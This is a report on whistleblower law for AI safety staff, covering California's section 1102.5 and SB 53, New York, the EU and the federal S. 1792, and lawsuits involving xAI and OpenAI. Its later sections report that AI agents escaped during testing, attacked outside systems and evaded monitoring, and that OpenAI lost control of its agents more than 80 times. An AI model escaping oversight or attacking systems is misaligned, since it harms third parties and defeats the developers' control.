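The standard fits calls for more testing poorly. A tester usually asks for more time because nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous, but the law protects her only if she has good reason to believe that it is. Helen has evidence of a danger if the model broke into two of ten practice networks during her one week of tests. But if the company stopped the tests before she had any results, she can say only that it is taking an unknown risk, and a court might find that too speculative.

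### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers almost every employer in the state, according to a guide by the employment lawyer Kyle D. Smith (2026). As amended by the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), the section bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She must have told a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

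The section applies even if reporting such problems is part of the employee's job. Otherwise, an employer might argue that a safety tester who reports a danger is only doing her job.

If Helen tells her manager only that one week is too short, section 1102.5 does not protect her, because a short test is not illegal. But the state's newer AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If her company promised in its framework to run four weeks of hacking tests before a release, cutting them to one week may break the law, and her complaint becomes a report of a violation. She doesn't have to be right, as long as her belief is reasonable.

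An employee's protection can depend on how precisely her employer worded its promises. If a company promises only "appropriate testing", its staff have much less to report than if it promises four weeks of testing.

The section also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Much of what a tester knows about an unreleased model could be a trade secret, so Helen would be safer describing the missing tests than attaching the results.

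Once Helen has shown that the statute protects her report, section 1102.6 requires her to show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. It need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason.

"Clear and convincing" evidence, which section 1102.6 requires from the company, is a much higher standard than "more likely than not". Suppose the jury agrees that Helen's warning played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for poor teamwork. The company should lose under section 1102.6, even though a 60% chance would meet the lower standard.

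California also presumes in the employee's favour if the employer acts against them within 90 days of the protected activity. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) attributes this presumption to section 1102.5, among others, but in the statute it appears in section 98.6, which forbids retaliation for conduct described in several parts of the Labor Code, including the chapter that contains section 1102.5. Helen would therefore be wise to claim under both sections.

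The company dismissed Helen 49 days after her warning, so she would start with the presumption on her side, though the company could still rebut it. Complaints about her teamwork from April would help the company a lot, much more than complaints that her manager first wrote down in July. If the company had waited until 9 September, 100 days after her warning, Helen would have had to prove the link between the warning and her dismissal without the presumption.

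### SB 53

SB 53 added protections for people who warn of catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Unlike section 1102.5, it can protect a warning about legal conduct, but only if the law covers the employee who gives it and the risk is extreme.

California Labor Code § 1107.1 (2025) forbids developers of these models to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers.

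California Labor Code § 1107 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Helen probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, probably does not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of the term ambiguous and points out that other employees are still protected if they report a violation of SB 53. They lack protection only when they warn of a catastrophic risk that involves no rule violation.

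A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion, because California Labor Code § 1107.2 (2025) excludes lost equity value.

In the incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

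Helen fears that the model could break into hospital networks by itself, which would be a cyberattack without human oversight. She meets the threshold if she reasonably believes that such an attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients. If she instead fears that the model could coach a criminal through the same attack, her warning would probably fall outside the definition, however many patients might die. The criminal would be directing the attack, and expert help counts only for the four kinds of weapon.

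The permitted recipients are California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits other state agencies, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents. A report to that office could still qualify for protection under section 1102.5 if it concerned a violation of the law.

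Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who files one a monthly update. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with any officer or director accused in the report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use the channel.

SB 53 imposes the same burdens of proof as section 1102.6. It is unclear whether the 90-day presumption also applies, because section 98.6 refers to Chapter 5 of the Labor Code's provisions on employee conduct and SB 53's protections are in Chapter 5.1. If Helen can rely only on SB 53, she may have to prove the link between her warning and her dismissal without the presumption, even though they were only 49 days apart.

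On the other hand, section 1107.1 has no exception for trade secrets. It also lets Helen ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends, perhaps to return her to work. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when it decides. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for having no proper time limit for claims or set of remedies. The criticism is fair, since the section provides for lawyers' fees and court orders but doesn't mention back pay, although a claimant may combine it with other state laws.

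### New York and the European Union

Sayidali and colleagues mention New York as the exception among state laws. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If Helen worked in New York, she would not need to identify a broken promise in the company's framework or predict 50 casualties. She could tell a supervisor or a public body, but she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger.

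New York's burden of proof is less favourable to the claimant than California's. Section 740 gives the employer a defence if it acted for other reasons, but does not expressly require it to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, as California does.

The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and reduce any systemic risks they pose. Helen could argue that one week of tests was too little to meet this duty, although the Act does not prescribe four. The directive protects reports based on reasonable suspicion, including suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen, so she could report her concerns before the release.

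The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. If Helen shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. The directive sets no 90-day limit. Its rules are a minimum, and some member states protect more kinds of warning.

### Manager, regulator, assessor or journalist

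The table shows whether each law would protect Helen, assuming she works where it applies. The last row covers S. 1792, a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An outside assessor | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | If she reports a violation of law | If she reports a violation of law | No | No |
| SB 53 | For a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | Same, but only the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
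| New York's section 740 | For a violation or a substantial and specific danger | Same, normally after trying to notify the employer | No | No |
| EU directive | For a breach of the AI Act | For a breach of the AI Act | Not normally | In limited circumstances |
| S. 1792, if passed | For a violation, a security weakness or a poor response to a danger | Same, and Congress too | Probably not | No |

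Telling a manager is usually easiest, and it creates a record that the employer knew about the warning. Telling a regulator protects Helen about as well, provided she chooses the right regulator.

None of the US laws lists outside assessors as recipients of protected disclosures. An assessor such as METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company's management, though it may understand a warning about shortened tests better than any government office. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni would therefore find it hard to base a claim against OpenAI on their contacts with safety organisations alone. A claim based on what they told OpenAI's managers would be more promising.

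Suppose Helen warns her manager on 1 June, repeats the warning to an assessor on 10 June without permission, and is then dismissed. The law may protect the first conversation, but the company can say it dismissed her for the second. To win, it would have to show convincingly that it would have dismissed her for talking to the assessor even if she had never complained to her manager. Evidence that it had dismissed other employees for similar contacts would help it a great deal.

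Going to a journalist is even riskier, because no US law in the table protects a disclosure to the press. However, section 1102.5 also protects an employee whose employer punishes her because it believes she may go to the authorities. If the company learned that Helen had met a reporter and dismissed her for fear that she would next report a violation to the attorney general, she might still have a claim.

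The EU directive would usually protect Helen for going to the press only if she had first reported to an authority. The authority normally has three months to respond, so her 49 days would be too short unless an exception applied, such as an imminent danger to the public.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic US senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo to OpenAI's board might have qualified as a report of such a vulnerability.

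The bill would define an AI violation as either a breach of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore cover many of the dangers that section 1102.5 leaves out because they break no law, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature.

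Employees could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or someone else "working for the employer" who they reasonably believe can investigate the problem. A lawyer might argue that this description covers an assessor under contract to the company, but the argument looks weak for an independent nonprofit that takes no orders from it.

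Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The burdens of proof come from an aviation safety law and are essentially the same as California's. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Employers could not use contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

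Under S. 1792, an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The aviation law allows 90 days for that complaint, and the bill does not replace this deadline. Helen would apparently have to file by 18 October, 90 days after her dismissal, or lose the chance to go to court. The six-year limit described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to lawsuits.

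### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. In a letter to the committee's chairman, 22 groups backed it (US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version, H.R. 3460 (Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*).

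In June 2026 two of the bill's authors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress passes that bill every year. They add that the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

Grassley also tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Earlier that month, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried the same for a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, and Legal 500 described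 his bill as still pending on 5 November.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress had still not settled the final defence bill on 1 December. If the protections don't pass in that bill or separately before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

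Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's protections. It would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal ones, according to the office of Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who developed it with Obernolte from a wider draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) names California, New York and Illinois as the states affected. Trahan has since been working on a version that would override only weaker state laws. The final wording may determine whether either version would displace SB 53's whistleblower section as well as its rules for developers.

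### Objections to wider protection

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly argued that wider protection for whistleblowers could expose their trade secrets. A useful warning about a model may have to include the model's test results or design, and each additional reader could leak those details to a competitor or a foreign government.

Supporters can reply that the US proposals protect reports to authorities and managers, not to newspapers or rivals. Authorities can also keep a report secret. California's *SB 53*, for example, exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. Since 2016, federal law has shielded people from trade-secret claims when they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government.

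The objection is stronger against S. 1792's protection for reports to any member of Congress, because there are 535 voting members and the bill does not require them to keep what they receive confidential. Congress could fix this by directing technical secrets to a few committees with secure facilities. Employees could still report the same range of dangers.

An employee who expects to lose her job could send her manager a safety warning and then falsely claim that her dismissal was retaliation. Companies might keep poor performers for fear of a lawsuit, or delay a safe release to placate an employee whose concern is mistaken.

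Whistleblower laws usually protect an employee only if she reasonably believes what she reports. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would need only to act in good faith, but the bill, S. 1792, protects conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation or vulnerability. The bill's standard is stricter, because someone can sincerely believe a theory that no competent tester would accept. A warning also does not excuse poor work or misconduct, so a company that documented such problems before the warning can still dismiss the employee.

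Despite these safeguards, a company with an honest reason but poor records could lose under the clear and convincing standard, and even a weak claim is expensive to defend. But the employer controls the records and can improve them, while an employee can do little to make up for evidence she never had.

S. 1792 relies on vague standards, since reasonable people disagree about which dangers are substantial and how a company should respond to them. A jury might have to decide whether one week of tests and extra monitoring after release was an appropriate response to Helen's warning. Section 1102.5 avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a suspected violation of law, which a court can compare with the text of a rule.

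*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), proposes deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" because they are undefined. Helen would then need a reasonable belief only about the danger, not about the company's response. The change would simplify the law, but it would also protect more people, including an employee who reports a danger the company is already handling properly. The wider protection seems reasonable, because a junior tester often can't see what senior managers are doing about a problem, and protecting her report does not oblige them to change their plans.

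## Lawsuits and official inquiries

Laws against retaliation are of little use to an employee unless somebody can make the company show its records. A court can do this, and so can a state attorney general or a committee of Congress with a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, has asked a California court to rule that the company dismissed him illegally for raising safety concerns. California is suing OpenAI over how it tested its models, and 20 House Democrats have questioned the company about the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

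### The stages of a lawsuit

An accusation of retaliation can gain weight as it moves through a court:

1. The employee files a complaint, which sets out what she says happened. Her lawyers need some basis for it, but nobody has tested it yet.
2. The company responds. It can deny the facts, or it can ask the judge to end the case because the law would offer no remedy even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge assumes the facts are true when deciding this, so a ruling that the case may proceed is no evidence that they are.
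3. Each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Witnesses can still be mistaken, but a manager who knowingly lies commits a crime.
4. The company can ask for judgment without a trial. The judge then looks at the evidence and considers whether a reasonable jury could side with the employee.
5. At trial, a jury or judge decides what happened. The loser can appeal.

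Suppose Helen, the invented tester, sues the company that dismissed her. Her complaint would contain only her allegations. If the judge lets the case proceed, the ruling would show that the law may cover a warning like hers. Discovery might then turn up a 2 June message from her manager saying she had to go before the launch, or an April complaint about her teamwork. Either document would be much better evidence than her allegations or the judge's ruling. But if Helen and the company settle first, outsiders may never see it.

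### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first engineers and rose to lead research tooling for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had named him president the week before.

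Much of the complaint is about Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised Kim. Kim says he warned repeatedly that xAI was releasing its chatbot, Grok, without enough testing or guardrails. He says Ba once told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, the complaint also accuses Ba of misrepresenting data about the Grok Code 1 model to avoid checks that EU rules required.

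In mid-September 2025, Kim was about to present his safety findings and recommendations to xAI's leaders. Before he could, he says, Ba called him into his office and told him they should go their separate ways.

If this account is accurate, Ba knew about Kim's complaints and had clashed with him over them before dismissing him. The timing is also better evidence of retaliation than it is for most safety researchers, because Kim's main job was building research tools and his dismissal prevented a particular presentation. A calendar entry and slides could confirm that he had planned the presentation. The date when Ba decided to dismiss him matters more. If Ba had told the personnel department in August that he wanted Kim out because of missed deadlines, and Kim didn't schedule the presentation until September, the timing would be a coincidence.

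Kim's farewell post is weak evidence for either side. "September was my last month at xAI!" he wrote on X on 3 October 2025, before praising the systems his team had built, as quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*. xAI's lawyers could ask why he sounded so cheerful if he had just lost his job for warning about safety, but people looking for their next job rarely advertise a dismissal.

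Some of Kim's warnings look reasonable in hindsight. xAI publicly apologised after Grok produced extremist rants and likened itself to Hitler under the name "MechaHitler". Kim says he then re-evaluated the model's political bias. These events could help him show that he had good reason for his concerns, but not that Ba dismissed him because of them.

Kim accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. SB 53, the state's AI law, took effect only in January 2026, so he has to rely on older rules such as section 1102.5, which protects reports of legal violations but not general warnings of danger. That may be why his complaint, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, alleges that xAI's neglect of safety made the company almost certain to break the law, for example by promoting discrimination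 or helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

xAI could answer that Kim was predicting violations, not reporting them. His allegation about the EU checks is more specific, but section 1102.5 refers to federal, state and local rules. His lawyers may therefore have to argue that misleading European regulators also broke an American law. If any of his complaints do qualify, California's 90-day presumption of retaliation could cover those he made after about the middle of June 2025.

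The complaint mostly does not blame Elon Musk. Kim says Musk told xAI's managers to test their models properly and that Ba ignored the instruction. If so, xAI can't easily argue that Kim lost his job for resisting company policy, since he was asking for what its owner wanted. The company may prefer to blame Ba, who left in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, but an employer is usually responsible when a supervisor dismisses someone on its behalf. Ba would be an important witness. He no longer depends on xAI for his salary, but he has his own reputation to defend.

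Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the first reports appeared in June, so the case then consisted of one side's untested allegations. Kim filed it three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could hurt the company most. The timing has no bearing on why Ba dismissed him, though Kim may have chosen it to get a quick settlement. Ba's messages about Kim from that summer would help show the reason for the dismissal, as would anything Musk wrote when, as the complaint alleges, he had to intervene.

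### Two employees who asked OpenAI for closer monitoring

Months before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) revealed the exchange on 29 September.

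This is one of the clearest requests for closer monitoring at any AI company, and the evidence for it is good because reporters saw the emails. But the reporters paraphrased them, so readers can't tell exactly what the two asked for or whether the executives gave other reasons for refusing. The two also said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

The report does not name the employees or describe any reprisal against them. It says they were not authorised to speak publicly, which suggests that they still had their jobs in September. Their experience is therefore evidence that OpenAI disregarded a safety request, but not that it punished anyone for making one. Anonymity protects them, but it would also prevent outsiders from connecting any later dismissal with the warning.

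OpenAI's later work suggests the two had a point. In late October the company said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because engineers who already know what an attack looked like can design a system to catch it. Even so, the result suggests closer monitoring could have given OpenAI time to step in.

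The New York Times reported that other employees also raised concerns for months about monitoring and about the software OpenAI used for everyday safety work. Two of them said the company dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

OpenAI also sometimes reacted irritably to outsiders who found flaws in its systems. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron reported a way to break in. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

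Employees said that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. An investigator trying to learn how the company regarded the two employees would probably start with Stuckey's and Brockman's messages, although the report does not identify the executives who answered the warning.

### The letter from House Democrats

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 19 other House Democrats cited the two employees' warning in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October. The letter contains 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers ask what Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this a reason to dismiss them. They also ask whether the company has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns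 or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

Specific answers would fill some of the largest gaps in what is known about the dispute. If OpenAI named the documents and the rules, outsiders could start to judge whether its reason was real. A list of other dismissals would be less useful without a list of people who shared similar information and kept their jobs. Constantin mentions no question about people who kept their jobs.

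The Democrats call the three "apparent whistleblowers" and ask Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. OpenAI could hardly make that promise without conditions, because safety information can include the design of an unreleased model. It could more realistically promise not to dismiss employees who share such information with assessors it has approved, though this would not help an employee who wanted to approach an assessor without its permission.

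OpenAI has no legal duty to answer a letter from the minority party. Any answer from Altman would not be under oath, and he could leave out whatever he liked. In August, Casar and 18 other members asked the Speaker of the House, the Republican Mike Johnson, to call the chief executives of the largest AI companies to public hearings. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* points out that only Johnson could make those hearings happen. This could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their committees can issue subpoenas.

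Rep. Greg Casar had sent an earlier letter to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, with a deadline of 24 August, and OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar's office (2026) published his assessment, "Your response was insufficient," and his complaint that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. According to the October letter, OpenAI's reply also never mentioned the two employees' warning. OpenAI may have left it out deliberately, or the people who drafted the reply may not have known about the emails.

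The deadline for replying to the October letter was 13 November. Casar's office published OpenAI's August reply online, so it may well publish any reply to the October letter too.

Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had already written to Altman in 2024, after employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, according to Whistleblower Network News. They asked about the tests and about agreements that might stop staff from reporting risks to regulators. The two employees' emails suggest that some staff still had much the same complaint about testing two years later.

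### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has far more power than Casar to obtain records. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI that month and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested its models. He also claims that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

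The two claims concern OpenAI's testing and its public statements, so a win for California would not be a ruling on how the company treats its staff or why it dismissed anyone.

The employees' warning could still matter a great deal to the case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its opening paragraphs, on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Those paragraphs mention signs the company "ignored or missed" in the weeks before the attack, but not the warnings from employees. Emails in which staff told executives about poor monitoring months earlier would be strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the attack, and would undercut any defence that nobody inside had noticed the problem.

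Bonta has had trouble getting documents from OpenAI even with a subpoena. According to the complaint, the company gave his office little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). In a lawsuit, he can ask a judge to order the company to produce more. The judge might seal some of it to protect trade secrets, so the public could learn less than the state does.

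OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Pusateri pointed out that the company had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, which gives his point some support but does not show that OpenAI's monitoring was good enough.

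According to Infobae, Altman rejected California's account at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, but called the incident "a complete error". He defended releasing models in stages because some risks appear only when people use them. That is a reasonable argument against keeping a finished model in testing for years, but a poor answer to this lawsuit, which concerns experimental models that escaped while OpenAI was still testing them.

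The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though it might count them differently. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta is also seeking an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order would probably matter much more to the company than the penalties.

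Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This gives OpenAI's staff a safer route than speaking to reporters, as the two employees did. The state could also call former employees as witnesses, such as Korbak and Balesni, who both worked on the investigation of the attack. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a witness from answering a subpoena.

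Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman comes closer to addressing how employees were treated. Announcing the suit in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT. That could mean that OpenAI retaliated against the people who gave the warnings, but it could equally mean that the company hid the warnings from its customers.

### What courts and agencies have found

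In May 2026, the jury in a major case about OpenAI rejected Musk's claim that the company had strayed from its original mission to benefit humanity. Witnesses in such a trial may testify about how a company treated its safety staff. But the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had retaliated against any of those staff, so the verdict is not evidence for or against the employees in other disputes.

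Satrajit Chatterjee's suit against Google alleges retaliation but does not concern safety. He and several colleagues wrote a paper challenging Google's claim, published in Nature in 2021, that its software could lay out parts of computer chips at least as well as human engineers. Google declined to publish the paper and dismissed him in March 2022, saying it had good cause. He sued as a whistleblower. His complaint is closer to Timnit Gebru's objection to Google's control over research papers than to a call for longer tests. Even a complete victory would show only that Google had punished a researcher for disputing its results.

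No court or agency is publicly known to have found that an AI company retaliated against a safety researcher. Kim's case could produce a ruling on whether xAI punished an engineer for asking for more safety testing, but only if it goes to trial.
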